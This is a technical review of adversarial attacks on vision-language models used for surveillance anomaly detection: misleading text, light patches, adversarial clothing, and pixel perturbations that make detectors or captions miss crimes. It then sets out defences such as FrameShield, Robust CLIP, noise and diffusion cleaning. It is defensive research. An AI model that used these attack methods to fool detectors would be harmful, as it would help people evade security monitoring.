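Training a model to resist tiny perturbations doesn't seem to help it resist misleading text. *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (Jia, MaungMaung et al., April 2026) audited 22 VLMs, including versions of CLIP whose developers had used adversarial training. On photographs of objects with misleading labels attached, the adversarially trained versions were right only 31.6% of the time, less often than standard CLIP. They also did worse on a set of difficult but unaltered photographs. Heatmaps showed that they still relied too much on the text, though their attention was more spread out than standard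 CLIP's.

This makes sense because adversarial training of this kind teaches the encoder to ignore changes of a few brightness levels. A printed word is a much larger change, and standard training on captioned web images rewards reading it. SigLIP2, a newer family of image-text models, did best overall, so the choice of encoder may matter more here than adversarial training. However, the model families in the audit also differ in other ways, and the audit used only still images.

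### Coloured light and patterned clothing

*Challenging Vision-Language Models with Physically Deployable Multimodal Semantic Lighting Attacks* (Zhao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a small patch of coloured light can mislead a VLM. The researchers first simulated a semi-transparent triangle of light on 300 photographs, using the model's scores to search for the most damaging shape, colour and position. At its largest, the triangle would cover about 5% of a square image.

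The altered photographs lowered the accuracy of four CLIP models from 93–98% to 11–36%. An earlier attack with natural-looking light spots had lowered it by at most 3 points, so light alone doesn't explain the drop. The altered photographs also misled models that write text. LLaVA-1.5's score for correct answers fell from 68% to 24%, and that of one version of BLIP-2 fell from 63% to 6%.

There is much less evidence from physical tests. Zhao and colleagues projected light onto everyday objects and filmed them for a few seconds with a phone on a tripod. Some CLIP models made mistakes in many of the frames, but OpenAI's CLIP, which had the lowest accuracy in the simulation, was among the models that made fewer mistakes under real light. People's movements would also be a problem for a thief, because the search fits the light to a single still view. The light could also attract attention, since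 a sudden change in brightness caused a false alarm in Kim and colleagues' car park video.

An adversarial pattern on clothing has the advantage of moving with the person. In *Wearable Logo, Silent Hijack*, Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026) kept the outline of a familiar logo and changed its colours and position until CLIP assigned the image to a chosen category, such as "elephant". The same design worked on both a visible-light image and its infrared counterpart in 29% to 90% of image pairs, depending on the dataset, while a random patch never succeeded.

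Despite the paper's title, the researchers added the logos digitally rather than having people wear them. They also optimised a new design for each pair of images, whereas a shirt needs one pattern that works from every angle. Across six models, correct written answers about the visible-light images fell by only 2 to 7 points. A detector that still describes two people fighting has caught the anomaly, even if CLIP's top label for the image is wrong. LAVAD may be more vulnerable because it relies on captions, and the altered images led the six models to mention the false object in about 30% of their captions.

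Other designs try to hide the wearer from person detectors, the software that finds people in images. *AdvTiles* (2026) proposes camouflage clothing for this purpose, and *Thermally Activated Dual-Modal Adversarial Clothing against AI Surveillance Systems* (2025) covers both visible and infrared images. An anomaly detector such as VERA doesn't need to find people before it scores a clip. Kim and colleagues' detector is more likely to be affected, because one of its three branches relies on boxes around tracked objects. Clothing that removed a burglar's box might make that branch miss the burglary, although the other two could still detect it.

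## Adversarial training for anomaly detection

Adversarial training is the most direct defence against pixel attacks. Researchers attack the detector throughout training and teach it to score the attacked videos correctly. Nafez and colleagues used this approach to build FrameShield, which they describe as the first adversarial training method designed for weakly supervised video anomaly detection. No later robust detector seems to build on FrameShield, so nearly all the evidence comes from their own paper.

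### Training on the worst case

Let Θ be the detector's parameters, V a training video, Y the labels of its segments and L the training loss. Ordinary training looks for the parameters that make the average loss as small as possible. Adversarial training uses a min-max objective:

min over Θ of E[ max L(V + δ, Y) ], with |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel value i.

The attacker looks for the perturbation δ that does the most damage to the current detector (the maximum), and the trainer looks for parameters that keep that damage small (the minimum). In practice, FrameShield runs ten steps of PGD on each batch of videos, then updates the parameters using the perturbed versions. It computes new perturbations each time because the detector keeps changing. The ten steps add ten forward and backward passes, so training takes roughly 11 times as much computation. The whole process took about 30 hours on two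 consumer graphics cards.

The loss sums one term per segment. For a segment with anomaly score S, the term is −log S if the label is "abnormal" and −log(1 − S) if it is "normal". An attacker who maximizes this loss lowers the scores of abnormal segments and raises those of normal ones, as in the frame-level attack on undefended detectors.

This loss needs a label for every segment, which weak supervision doesn't fully provide. All segments of a normal video are normal, but the label on an abnormal video indicates only that something abnormal happens somewhere in it.

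One way around this is to attack the video's overall score during training, but such attacks are too weak to reverse a ranking, so the detector never learns to resist attacks that can. When Nafez and colleagues trained a detector this way, its overall AUROC under the frame-level attack was 37.1% on ShanghaiTech. That was better than the 2.0% it scored with ordinary training, but still worse than guessing.

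### Do wrong labels do more harm here?

The alternative is to have an ordinary detector predict the missing labels. Some predictions will be wrong, and Nafez and colleagues argue that wrong labels do more harm in adversarial training than in ordinary training. Suppose the detector labels a segment of a robbery "normal". To increase the loss, the attack makes the segment look even more abnormal to the detector. Training then teaches the detector to classify the altered segment as normal.

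The argument is plausible, but they don't measure the effect, and a simple calculation gives some reason to doubt it. In each update, the pull on a segment's log-odds is proportional to the difference between its score and its label (1 for abnormal, 0 for normal). If an abnormal segment scores 0.9, the pull is 0.1 with the correct label and 0.9 with the wrong one, or nine times as strong. If an attack then shifts the log-odds by 2 in whichever direction increases the loss, the score with the correct label falls to 0.55 and the pull grows to 0.45. With the wrong label, the score rises to 0.985 and the pull grows only to 0.985, about twice as strong as with the correct label. Because wrong labels now carry less relative weight, any extra harm must come from what the detector learns from the exaggerated examples.

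Evidence from research on images is also mixed. Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues proved in *How benign is benign overfitting?* (2020) that, under certain conditions, a classifier that perfectly fits mislabelled training data must be vulnerable, because an attacker can move a correctly classified input close to a mislabelled one. But they found that adversarially trained networks avoid fitting some of the wrong labels. The survey *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks* (2020) also reports that adversarial training makes networks more robust to label errors.

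*Label Noise in Adversarial Training* (Dong, Liu and Shang, 2021), which Nafez and colleagues cite, is about a different kind of error, in which a label that fits the original image may no longer fit the perturbed one. This should matter little when the perturbation is too faint to see.

Results elsewhere in the FrameShield paper support the claim, at least on ShanghaiTech. With ordinary training, a version with real frame labels had an overall AUROC of 98.1% on clean video, compared with 97.4% for FrameShield, which estimates the labels. With adversarial training, the figures were 95.4% and 89.5%. AUROC without real labels was therefore 0.7 points lower in ordinary training and 5.9 points lower in adversarial training. FrameShield also trains on synthetic anomalies, which may account for part of the difference.

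### FrameShield step by step

FrameShield's training has four steps:

1. **Train an ordinary detector.** PromptMIL, the detector attacked in the earlier experiments, cuts each video into chunks of 16 frames. X-CLIP, a version of CLIP for video, turns each chunk into a vector f and the prompts "Normal" and "Abnormal" into vectors tₙ and tₐ. The chunk's anomaly score is exp(f·tₐ) / (exp(f·tₐ) + exp(f·tₙ)). The training loss compares the highest chunk score with the video's label.
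2. **Guess the missing labels.** PromptMIL scores the abnormal training videos, and every chunk that scores above 0.5 gets the label "abnormal". This is easier than scoring new footage, because PromptMIL has already trained on these videos.
3. **Make synthetic anomalies.** A procedure called Spatiotemporal Region Distortion damages part of a normal video in a known place and at a known time.
4. **Train on attacked videos.** The detector trains for 40 epochs on all of this material, with PGD perturbations of up to 0.5/255. The video encoder changes during training, while the text encoder stays fixed.

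The third step creates a synthetic anomaly from a run of frames in a normal video. It uses Grad-CAM, a method that highlights the parts of an image that most influence a classifier, to look for a foreground object in the first frame. It draws a rectangle around the largest highlighted region and applies several severe distortions inside it. The rectangle then moves along a random curve through the following frames, with new distortions in each.

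Synthetic anomalies, such as a scrambled rectangle moving across a car park, have exact labels because the procedure records which frames it has altered, but they don't look much like real anomalies such as robberies. The guessed labels are less reliable, but they apply to footage of real crimes and accidents.

### Results at half a brightness level

The table shows FrameShield's AUROC with and without a 1,000-step PGD attack at a budget of 0.5/255. The second column shows results for the same system trained without attacks.

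| Dataset | Ordinary training, clean, overall | FrameShield, clean, overall | FrameShield, attacked, overall | FrameShield, clean, within-anomaly | FrameShield, attacked, within-anomaly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCSD Ped2 | 98.6% | 97.1% | 81.3% | 94.3% | 91.3% |
| ShanghaiTech | 97.4% | 89.5% | 87.1% | 62.3% | 61.9% |
| TAD | 93.4% | 85.1% | 77.2% | 50.9% | 30.0% |
| UCF-Crime | 87.8% | 80.2% | 78.7% | 60.1% | 53.4% |
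| MSAD | 86.3% | 78.9% | 76.2% | 64.4% | 60.2% |

On ShanghaiTech and UCF-Crime, the attack lowers overall AUROC by only about 2 points. The version with ordinary training falls to between 5.4% and 9.3% across the five datasets, so guessed labels and synthetic anomalies provide no protection unless the detector trains on attacked videos.

Nafez and colleagues also tried adversarial training on four other detectors. On ShanghaiTech, all four then had an AUROC between 15.4% and 18.3% under attack. Two of them, RTFM and VadCLIP, keep their pretrained encoders frozen, so the training can't change the part of the detector that processes the perturbed video first. UMIL trains its encoder but reached only 18.3%, which the researchers attribute mainly to its use of the highest segment score and its sensitivity to wrong labels. The comparison is good evidence against simply adding attacks to existing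 training methods, but it doesn't show whether these detectors would resist attacks if trained with FrameShield's labels.

FrameShield's abstract reports an average gain of 71.0% in overall AUROC. This matches the difference between FrameShield's average of 80.1% under attack and the 9.1% of MGFN, the strongest of the older detectors under attack on average, so it is a gain in percentage points over a detector with no defence. The gain over the adversarially trained version of UMIL is about 60 points on the three datasets they have in common.

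FrameShield's introduction gives different figures, a gain of nearly 53% overall and 68.5% on abnormal videos. The second figure can't be in percentage points, since FrameShield's average within-anomaly AUROC under attack is only 59.4%. Both figures match those in *PatchGuard* (Nafez et al., 2025), an earlier paper with the same first author on a defence for industrial and medical images, so they may be in the FrameShield paper by mistake.

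### The cost on clean video

Adversarial training lowers FrameShield's clean overall AUROC by 7.4 to 8.3 points on four of the five datasets. On UCF-Crime, FrameShield then performs about as well as LAVAD, which needs no anomaly data. Nafez and colleagues consider the trade-off normal and point out that the ImageNet accuracy of ResNet-50, an image classifier, fell from 75.8% to 65.8% after adversarial training.

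Sanyal and colleagues offer a partial explanation for such losses. Their adversarially trained networks failed to fit some wrong labels, but also failed to fit unusual examples with correct labels, such as a rare kind of dog. This could be a particular problem for anomaly detection, where the unusual examples are often the ones that matter.

A different training loss, TRADES, recovers some of the clean performance but gives up much more robustness. It combines the ordinary loss on clean video with a penalty for changing the prediction when the video is perturbed. With this loss, FrameShield's overall AUROC on UCF-Crime rose from 80.2% to 82.4% on clean video but fell from 78.7% to 67.1% under attack. Its within-anomaly AUROC under attack fell from 53.4% to 25.6%.

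Whether the defence is worth the lower AUROC on clean footage depends on how often attacks happen. By a crude weighted average of the clean and attacked AUROC on UCF-Crime, FrameShield beats the version with ordinary training only if more than about 10% of the footage is under attack. Real attacks are presumably much rarer. But a thief would attack the footage of the theft, so an operator might reasonably accept worse results on ordinary days to keep that footage useful.

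### What the guessed labels and synthetic anomalies contribute

The next table shows overall and within-anomaly AUROC under attack for different kinds of adversarial training. All four versions use the same kind of detector.

| Training | TAD | UCF-Crime | MSAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video labels only | 26.1% / 5.9% | – | 26.6% / 11.3% |
| Guessed labels | 73.2% / 7.1% | 71.3% / 15.4% | 64.2% / 21.7% |
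| Synthetic anomalies | 70.3% / 18.7% | 68.2% / 39.4% | 62.0% / 49.7% |
| Both | 77.2% / 30.0% | 78.7% / 53.4% | 76.2% / 60.2% |

Guessed labels account for most of the gain in overall AUROC over training with video labels only. They only slightly improve within-anomaly AUROC, which is the metric the synthetic anomalies improve most. On UCF-Crime, adding synthetic anomalies raises overall AUROC by 7.4 points and within-anomaly AUROC by 38. This makes sense because guessed labels are most often wrong about which part of an abnormal video is abnormal, and the synthetic anomalies have exact labels for this.

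Poorly made synthetic anomalies can leave the detector less robust than using none. When the distorted rectangle stayed in one place, overall AUROC under attack on TAD was 53.2%, 20 points lower than with no synthetic anomalies. Starting from a random region instead of a foreground object gave 66.2%, also lower than with none. Replacing Grad-CAM with the object detector YOLO to find the object made little difference, changing the result by 2 points or less on each of the three datasets tested.

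The choice of detector for estimating the labels doesn't seem to matter much either. With labels from RTFM, MGFN or UMIL instead of PromptMIL, overall AUROC under attack changed by at most 2.4 points. Nafez and colleagues don't report within-anomaly AUROC for this test, although wrong labels should affect it most.

The table shows why that omission matters. It gives FrameShield's results on ShanghaiTech at different score thresholds for guessing which chunks to label "abnormal".

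| Threshold | Clean, overall | Attacked, overall | Attacked, within-anomaly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 95.4% | 89.3% | 21.7% |
| 0.4 | 92.0% | 89.0% | 49.9% |
| 0.5 | 89.5% | 87.1% | 61.9% |
| 0.6 | 92.3% | 88.9% | 53.6% |
| 0.7 | 93.8% | 88.5% | 23.4% |

The threshold of 0.5 gives the worst overall AUROC but by far the best within-anomaly AUROC under attack. A researcher who looked only at overall AUROC would choose 0.3 and get a detector that mostly ranks normal frames above abnormal ones in attacked videos of real incidents.

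A low threshold labels more of each abnormal video as abnormal, which may train the detector to raise its score for the whole video. That would explain the pattern at 0.3 but not the similar one at 0.7. Moving the threshold from 0.5 to 0.4 also lowers within-anomaly AUROC under attack by 12 points, a surprisingly large drop. Nafez and colleagues say that clean predictions are usually confident, in which case this move should change few labels.

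### Stronger and different attacks

A defence can look good because the attack used to test it is weak. Nafez and colleagues therefore also used AutoAttack, which combines several attacks, including one that doesn't use gradients. They replaced its classification losses with the sum of anomaly scores from their own attack and removed one loss that needs at least three classes. They adapted another attack, A³, in the same way. A³ learns which starting directions work well and stops attacking difficult segments so it can use more computation on the rest.

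| Attack on FrameShield | TAD | UCF-Crime | MSAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.1% / 50.9% | 80.2% / 60.1% | 78.9% / 64.4% |
| PGD, 1,000 steps | 77.2% / 30.0% | 78.7% / 53.4% | 76.2% / 60.2% |
| AutoAttack | 73.1% / 27.3% | 72.1% / 50.3% | 74.7% / 58.2% |
| A³ | 73.6% / 27.2% | 71.5% / 48.7% | 73.6% / 56.9% |
| NES, black-box | 84.2% / 44.5% | 79.8% / 58.1% | 78.4% / 64.1% |
| Bandit, black-box | 83.5% / 43.9% | 79.3% / 57.7% | 77.9% / 63.8% |

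Each cell gives overall and within-anomaly AUROC. On UCF-Crime, PGD lowers FrameShield's overall AUROC by 1.5 points, and A³ lowers it by 8.7. Even 1,000 steps of PGD evidently missed most of the damage possible within the same budget, so the headline results understate it. A future attack may do more. FrameShield still does far better than undefended detectors do under PGD.

The two query-based black-box attacks, NES and Bandit, each lower FrameShield's overall AUROC by less than 2 points. They do less damage than the white-box attacks, which is reassuring because the opposite result would suggest that the defence merely hides useful gradients from PGD. But the appendix omits the number of queries used and the attacks' effect on an undefended detector, so the small losses could be due to weak attacks.

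Another test limits the total change to the video instead of the change to each pixel value. The total change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. With a limit of 64/255, or about 0.25, overall AUROC on ShanghaiTech fell to 70.4%, compared with 87.1% under the usual attack, even though the usual attack can make a larger total change. It can reach about 0.76 in a single frame by moving all 150,528 values by half a level.

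The damage is probably larger because a limit on the total change allows big changes to a few important pixels, and FrameShield was not trained on such changes. According to the table's caption, the detector was trained with the usual per-pixel limit, but the accompanying text says that training and testing used the same limits. If the caption is right, the defence is partly specific to the kind of perturbation used in training.

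### Telling videos apart and finding the event

FrameShield's weakest results are on TAD. Without an attack, its within-anomaly AUROC is 50.9%, about the same as guessing. Under attack it is 30.0%, so in abnormal videos a random normal frame gets a higher anomaly score than a random abnormal one 70% of the time. The overall AUROC of 77.2% depends mostly on comparisons with frames from normal videos.

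These comparisons can mask poor localization within abnormal videos. If 20% of TAD's normal test frames came from abnormal videos, for example, FrameShield would rank abnormal frames above frames from normal videos 93.7% of the time without an attack and 89.0% of the time with one. An operator could still learn that a recording probably contains an accident, but the frame scores would tend to point to the wrong part of it. That might be good enough for sorting an archive of short clips, but live monitoring requires a detector that can distinguish an accident from the ordinary traffic before it.

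*Look Inside Each Video* describes classifiers that give every frame of a video the same score and so cannot locate an event. The best of them reached 97.18% on ShanghaiTech and 81.40% on UCF-Crime, both higher than FrameShield's clean results, although the UCF-Crime comparison is approximate because FrameShield's result comes from only half of the videos. FrameShield's 87.1% under attack on ShanghaiTech is therefore weak evidence that it can locate events.

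Within-anomaly AUROC is a better test, but it also compares frames from different videos. *Look Inside Each Video* reports that at most 1.90% of the metric's comparisons on four common benchmarks are between frames of the same video. CLIP-TSA, another detector built on CLIP, scores 68.58% on the abnormal ShanghaiTech videos when all of their frames are ranked together, but 82.59% when each abnormal frame is compared only with normal frames from its own video. FrameShield's 62.3% on the same dataset could likewise understate or overstate how well it localizes anomalies. Computing AUROC within each video before and after the attack would settle this without further training.

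The overall figure may also depend on cues that have little to do with crime. Abdulaziz and Bondarev scored only normal footage from UCF-Crime and found that every detector they examined gave scores that varied systematically with the video's resolution and colour encoding. A perturbation of half a brightness level can hardly change either property, so adversarial training might push a detector towards relying on them. This is speculative, because their audit didn't include FrameShield or any other adversarially trained detector. They also found that most of these biases affected normal and abnormal frames alike and largely cancelled out in overall AUROC, with colour encoding the main exception.

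### Training with larger perturbations

FrameShield trains with a small perturbation budget because training broke down with larger ones. Nafez and colleagues tested this on ShanghaiTech with real frame labels, varying only the training budget. Every attack in the table has a budget of 0.5/255.

| Training budget | Clean, overall | Attacked, overall | Clean, within-anomaly | Attacked, within-anomaly |
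|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.1% | 2.1% | 83.6% | 1.4% |
| 0.3/255 | 96.2% | 82.8% | 75.3% | 60.6% |
| 0.5/255 | 95.4% | 90.1% | 71.6% | 67.2% |
| 1/255 | 68.1% | 26.1% | 69.7% | 15.4% |
| 2/255 | 63.4% | 23.9% | 65.3% | 12.9% |

The detector trained to resist changes of a full brightness level (1/255) doesn't resist even changes of half a level, so it never learned the defence properly. Its clean within-anomaly AUROC hardly changed, while its overall AUROC fell by 27 points, so it mainly lost the ability to tell abnormal videos from normal ones.

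Nafez and colleagues attribute the failure on ShanghaiTech to the size of the input, since a 100-frame video has about 15 million pixel values that the attack can change. Wrong labels can cause a similar failure. *Mitigating the Impact of Labeling Errors on Training via Rockafellian Relaxation* (2024) reports that adversarial training on handwritten digits lost much of its accuracy when some training labels were wrong and the test perturbations were much smaller than the training ones. But the ShanghaiTech test used real labels, so guessed labels can't be the cause there.

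The limit may not be fundamental. Raising the training budget gradually from 0.1/255 to 2/255 produced a detector that kept a clean overall AUROC of 88.1% on ShanghaiTech and scored 86.5% under attack. The paper concludes that this is no real improvement over a fixed budget of 0.5/255, but the table doesn't give the test attack's budget. If it was 0.5/255, as in most of the paper, the test couldn't show the main benefit of training with larger perturbations, which is resistance to larger attacks. If it was 2/255, the result is much better than the paper suggests. Testing the same detector at several budgets would show which is the case.

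The smallest change an attacker can save in an ordinary video file at full resolution is one pixel level (1/255), twice FrameShield's budget. The transfer attacks that worked on video MLLMs changed pixels by several levels, up to 16. The FrameShield paper has no results for per-pixel changes clearly larger than half a level, so the defence may not hold against someone who alters a video file.

### From scores to explanations

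FrameShield is a VLM but not an MLLM, so it produces no written explanation for an attacker to change. An operator could use it to raise alarms and have an MLLM describe the flagged footage. The alarms would then have some protection from attacks, but an attacker could still make the MLLM describe a robbery as a customer paying at the till.

Applying the same training to an MLLM would be harder than replacing X-CLIP with a larger model. Each PGD step would have to pass through the language model as well as the vision encoder. The labels would also be too coarse. A robbery and a fire are both correctly labeled "abnormal", so training on that label wouldn't penalize a detector that confuses the two in its explanation. An easier option is to make only the MLLM's vision encoder robust, which requires neither anomaly labels nor changes to the language model.

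## Protecting the multimodal model itself

To protect an MLLM's explanations as well as its alarms, an operator could use a vision encoder that resists perturbations, clean each frame before the MLLM receives it, or check frames for signs of an attack. Researchers have tested these defences on still images, but nobody seems to have tested any of them on an MLLM-based video anomaly detector.

### Keeping the features where they were

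*Robust CLIP* (Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues, 2024) fine-tunes CLIP's image encoder φ to minimize

E[ max ‖φ(x + δ) − φ₀(x)‖² ], with |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel value i.

Here φ₀ is the original encoder, which stays frozen. The maximum is an attack that pushes the features of image x as far as possible from their original values, much like the untargeted attack of Zini and colleagues. Training, which requires no labels or captions, teaches the new encoder to return the original features even under this attack. Because the features of clean images also stay close to the originals, an MLLM built on CLIP can use the new encoder without retraining.

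Staying close to CLIP also protects its general knowledge. *Navigating the Trade-off* (Xu and Sun, 2025), a review of eight papers on defending CLIP, reports that when researchers instead used standard adversarial training on ImageNet labels, the model became more robust on ImageNet, but its accuracy on 15 other datasets collapsed. That would be a serious problem for a zero-shot anomaly detector, which has no other source of knowledge about fights and accidents.

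Robust CLIP doesn't work with every detector. For example, VERA uses InternVL2-8B, which has its own vision encoder, so an operator would have to repeat Robust CLIP's training on that encoder.

### Testing an encoder before building the model

Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, argue that keeping an encoder close to CLIP limits how robust it can become. They instead use public encoders that other researchers trained adversarially on a large scale. Building an MLLM around each candidate takes a lot of compute, so they first run an alignment test that takes less.

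Let φ_r be the robust encoder and φ_c CLIP's. The test learns a matrix W that minimizes the average of

1 − cos(φ_c(x), W·φ_r(x)),

so that the converted features point in the same direction as CLIP's. It then classifies images by comparing the converted features with CLIP's text vectors for the class names, while a ten-step PGD attack changes each pixel value by up to 1/255. An encoder passes if a simple conversion makes its features match the right words and the match survives the attack.

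Two encoders, AdvXL-H and AdvXL-G, did well. They were trained adversarially on image-text pairs from the web and then on ImageNet. Four encoders trained adversarially on ImageNet alone did much worse. Malik and colleagues conclude that training with text is the critical factor and that scale alone isn't enough. But the two better encoders also had far more training data, and the comparison includes no encoder trained on that much data without text.

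It is also unclear how well the test predicts performance in an MLLM. The full experiment included only three of these six encoders, and the encoders that did best in it weren't in the alignment comparison.

### Captions and answers under strong attacks

Malik and colleagues built versions of LLaVA-1.5, an open 7-billion-parameter MLLM, with different encoders. They attacked 500 images from each of two captioning and four question-answering datasets. Their basic attack is APGD, a form of PGD that adjusts its step size automatically. A stronger version tries several reference answers for each image, then repeats the attack at higher numerical precision on the images where it failed.

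The table gives average scores. Caption quality is in CIDEr points, which measure overlap with human captions and give more weight to distinctive words. AdvXLCLIP-L is an encoder the same size as the CLIP model in the table, adversarially trained on image-text pairs only.

| Vision encoder | Captions, clean | Captions, basic attack at 4/255 | Captions, strong attack at 8/255 | Answers, clean | Answers, strong attack at 8/255 |
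|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CLIP | 100.3 | 9.6 | 1.1 | 54.6% | 0.0% |
| Robust CLIP | 87.6 | 55.0 | 13.0 | 48.5% | 14.2% |
| ViT-B/16, trained on ImageNet only | 54.3 | 36.6 | 7.3 | 36.6% | 10.1% |
| AdvXL-G | 85.7 | 73.6 | 34.4 | 45.8% | 22.4% |
| AdvXLCLIP-L | 96.1 | 81.5 | 41.6 | 51.9% | 25.9% |
| AdvXLCLIP-L, rest of the MLLM also trained on attacks | 92.1 | 81.2 | 43.5 | 49.4% | 30.2% |

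With AdvXLCLIP-L, the model loses only about 4 points of caption quality on clean images and keeps 43% of its clean score under the strong attack, compared with 15% for Robust CLIP. These perturbations are up to 16 times as large as the half-level changes FrameShield was built to resist, so they would survive being saved in an ordinary image file. The defended model still loses more than half of its caption quality under the strong attack, so its captions could easily omit that a man is holding a knife.

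The attacker here has the gradients of the whole defended model, including the robust encoder, so the results are more credible than those from tests where the attacker doesn't know about the defence. The scores still depend on the attack's strength. At 8/255, Robust CLIP scores 39.0 for captions under the basic attack but only 13.0 under the strong one.

The last row of the table comes from adversarial training of the connector and language model with the robust encoder frozen. The same training failed on a model with ordinary CLIP, whose clean caption score fell from 100.3 to 54.8 and whose score under the strong attack was zero. Updating the robust encoder along with the rest lowered the caption score under attack from 43.5 to 35.1. These results fit the earlier finding that adversarial training failed for VadCLIP, whose frozen encoder was not robust. Freezing the encoder seems to be a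 problem only if the encoder is not already robust.

Targeted attacks are closer to the caption attack on Holmes-VAU. Malik and colleagues ran 10,000 steps of APGD on 25 images to force sentences such as "Please Reset Your Password". Nearly every attempt succeeded against ordinary CLIP, and most succeeded against Robust CLIP at 8/255, while AdvXLCLIP-L suppressed the attack. But those sentences were unrelated to the images. "There is no abnormal event" is a much more plausible description of a shop, so it may be easier to force.

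Changing the encoder also helps against transfer attacks. The version with AdvXL-G kept a caption score of about 110 on one dataset, the same as on clean images, when attacked with perturbations built on the version with ordinary CLIP. All of the models shared a language model, so the encoder seems to determine whether an attack transfers. This protection is limited because the robust encoders are also public, and an attacker could build the perturbation on the one the target model uses.

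If a detector has several encoders, all of them may need to be replaced with robust ones. When Malik and colleagues combined AdvXL-G with ordinary CLIP in one model, the caption score on that dataset under the basic attack at 4/255 fell from 93.2 to 18.1. VERA and LAVAD also use ImageBind to average their scores, so protecting only the MLLM or captioning model would leave that step open to attack.

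### Robust encoders in bad weather

The loss is small on clean images but larger on images with ordinary corruption. Malik and colleagues applied 15 kinds of corruption at five levels of severity. The table shows how much of its caption score each model lost between the mildest and most severe levels.

| Corruption | Ordinary CLIP | Robust CLIP | AdvXLCLIP-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 14% | 84% | 61% |
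| Contrast | 31% | 94% | 95% |
| Motion blur | 22% | 61% | 47% |
| Snow | 14% | 50% | 23% |
| Gaussian noise | 34% | 56% | 31% |
| JPEG compression | 11% | 8% | 3% |

The paper stresses that AdvXLCLIP-L generally does better than Robust CLIP. The comparison with ordinary CLIP matters more to a surveillance operator, and the robust encoders do much worse than ordinary CLIP in fog and at low contrast. The losses are smaller for question answering but follow the same pattern. On one dataset, contrast changes reduced AdvXLCLIP-L's performance by 37% and ordinary CLIP's by 13%.

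A possible reason is that adversarial training teaches an encoder to ignore small differences in brightness. In fog, a person may be only slightly brighter or darker than the background, so an encoder that ignores the attacker's changes may ignore the person as well. If so, an operator with an outdoor camera would get worse results in fog in exchange for protection against an attack that may never happen.

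Robust encoders can also make explanations less reliable on clean images. In a test of recognizing whether particular objects are present, the F1 score fell from 86.4 with ordinary CLIP to 77.1 with Robust CLIP, but only to 83.4 with AdvXLCLIP-L. Robustness to faint perturbations doesn't extend to misleading signs, since Jia and colleagues found that adversarially trained versions of CLIP still relied too much on written text.

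### Adding noise, and attackers who know about it

Another defence, which takes much less compute, is to add random noise to each image just before the model processes it. Malik and colleagues found that, under attack, this raised the scores of LLaVA with ordinary CLIP from near zero to levels comparable with those of the robust models, with little loss on clean images.

Without the robust encoder, the features of attacked images had a cosine similarity of 0.53 to those of the clean originals, and adding strong noise raised this to 0.71. With the robust encoder, the similarity was already about 0.95, and noise hardly changed it.

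The result is surprising in light of the linear example of the anomaly score s(x) = w·x. If n is random noise with mean zero, the average score of the attacked image is

E[w·(x + δ + n)] = w·x + w·δ,

so noise leaves the attacker's shift w·δ fully in place. Noise can only help because real networks are nonlinear and the attack depends on a narrow combination of pixel values that the noise disturbs. An attacker who expects noise can look for a perturbation that doesn't depend on such a narrow combination. One way is to maximize the average loss over K noisy copies,

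(1/K) · Σ L(x + δ + nₖ).

Malik and colleagues tested this attack, and the defence still helped substantially. But they say the gains don't extend to an attacker who has full access and adapts completely to the defence. They call the noise a "black-box" defence, which is slightly confusing because their attacker has the model's weights and gradients. The attacker just doesn't know the exact noise.

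A defence that stops PGD completely may only have hidden the gradient. Suppose a detector rounds every pixel value to the nearest multiple of 8 before scoring a frame. Small changes to a value of 99 leave the rounded value at 96, so the gradient is zero, PGD doesn't move, and the detector looks robust. PGD therefore can't find the attack that raises the value from 99 to 101, which changes the rounded value from 96 to 104. The rounding makes this attack stronger, because the model receives a change of 8 levels instead of 2.

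An attacker who knows about the rounding can get around this by ignoring the rounding step when computing the gradient. The resulting direction is approximate but often good enough. A test with ordinary PGD therefore can't distinguish a model that resists small changes from one that merely lacks a usable gradient, so a defence needs to be tested against an attacker who knows how it works and adapts to it.

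Warning the model in the prompt that an image might be adversarially perturbed hardly helps. When Malik and colleagues tried this, models with an ordinary CLIP encoder improved very little under the strong attack, while those with a robust encoder improved somewhat more.

### Cleaning frames with a diffusion model

In *Safeguarding Vision-Language Models*, Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2025) began by adding Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of about 25 brightness levels to the images in a general test of visual skills. The score of InternVL2-8B, the model used in VERA, fell from 59.9 to 54.4 out of 100, and its score on spatial questions fell from 69.7 to 61.1. These losses are modest for noise about 50 times the half-level budget.

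Noise also made models more likely to write offensive text. The researchers gave each model an image along with 1,200 provocative text prompts. InternVL2-8B's replies were toxic 50.5% of the time with a clean image and 57.2% of the time with a noisy one.

Their remedy, Robust-VLGuard, is a dataset of 4,467 general examples and 2,000 safety examples. They fine-tuned the models' vision encoders on it for about three hours, adding Gaussian noise to most of the images. InternVL2-8B then scored 56.2 on clean images and 52.5 on noisy ones, a drop of 3.7 points compared with 5.5 before the training. However, its score on noisy images was lower than before, possibly because safety examples tend to make models overcautious. MiniGPT-4, an older model, improved from 24.0 to 27.3 on noisy images.

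Training on random noise gave little protection against crafted perturbations. With perturbations of size 32/255, MiniGPT-4 wrote toxic text for 59.4% of attacked images before the training and 53.7% afterwards, although the rate for clean images fell from 34.8% to 16.0%.

Wang and colleagues therefore added DiffPure, a method that cleans the image with a diffusion model. Such a model learns to turn noise into realistic pictures by removing a little noise at a time. DiffPure first mixes noise into the image x,

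xₜ = √aₜ · x + √(1 − aₜ) · n,

where n is Gaussian noise and aₜ shrinks from nearly 1 towards 0 as the number of steps t grows. The diffusion model then removes the noise in t steps. The hope is that the added noise drowns the perturbation and the model restores only what belongs in a natural picture. The table shows how often the models wrote toxic text after the noise training. The attack budget is 32/255, and cleaning takes 50 steps.

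| Model | Clean image | Attacked image | Attacked and cleaned |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2-8B | 29.9% | 70.6% | 33.4% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 43.6% | 62.5% | 43.9% |
| MiniGPT-4-13B | 16.0% | 53.7% | 13.6% |

Noise training and cleaning work better together than cleaning alone. Together they bring all three models back to roughly their rates for clean images, whereas cleaning alone lowered MiniGPT-4's rate only from 59.4% to 45.5%, still well above its 34.8% for clean images.

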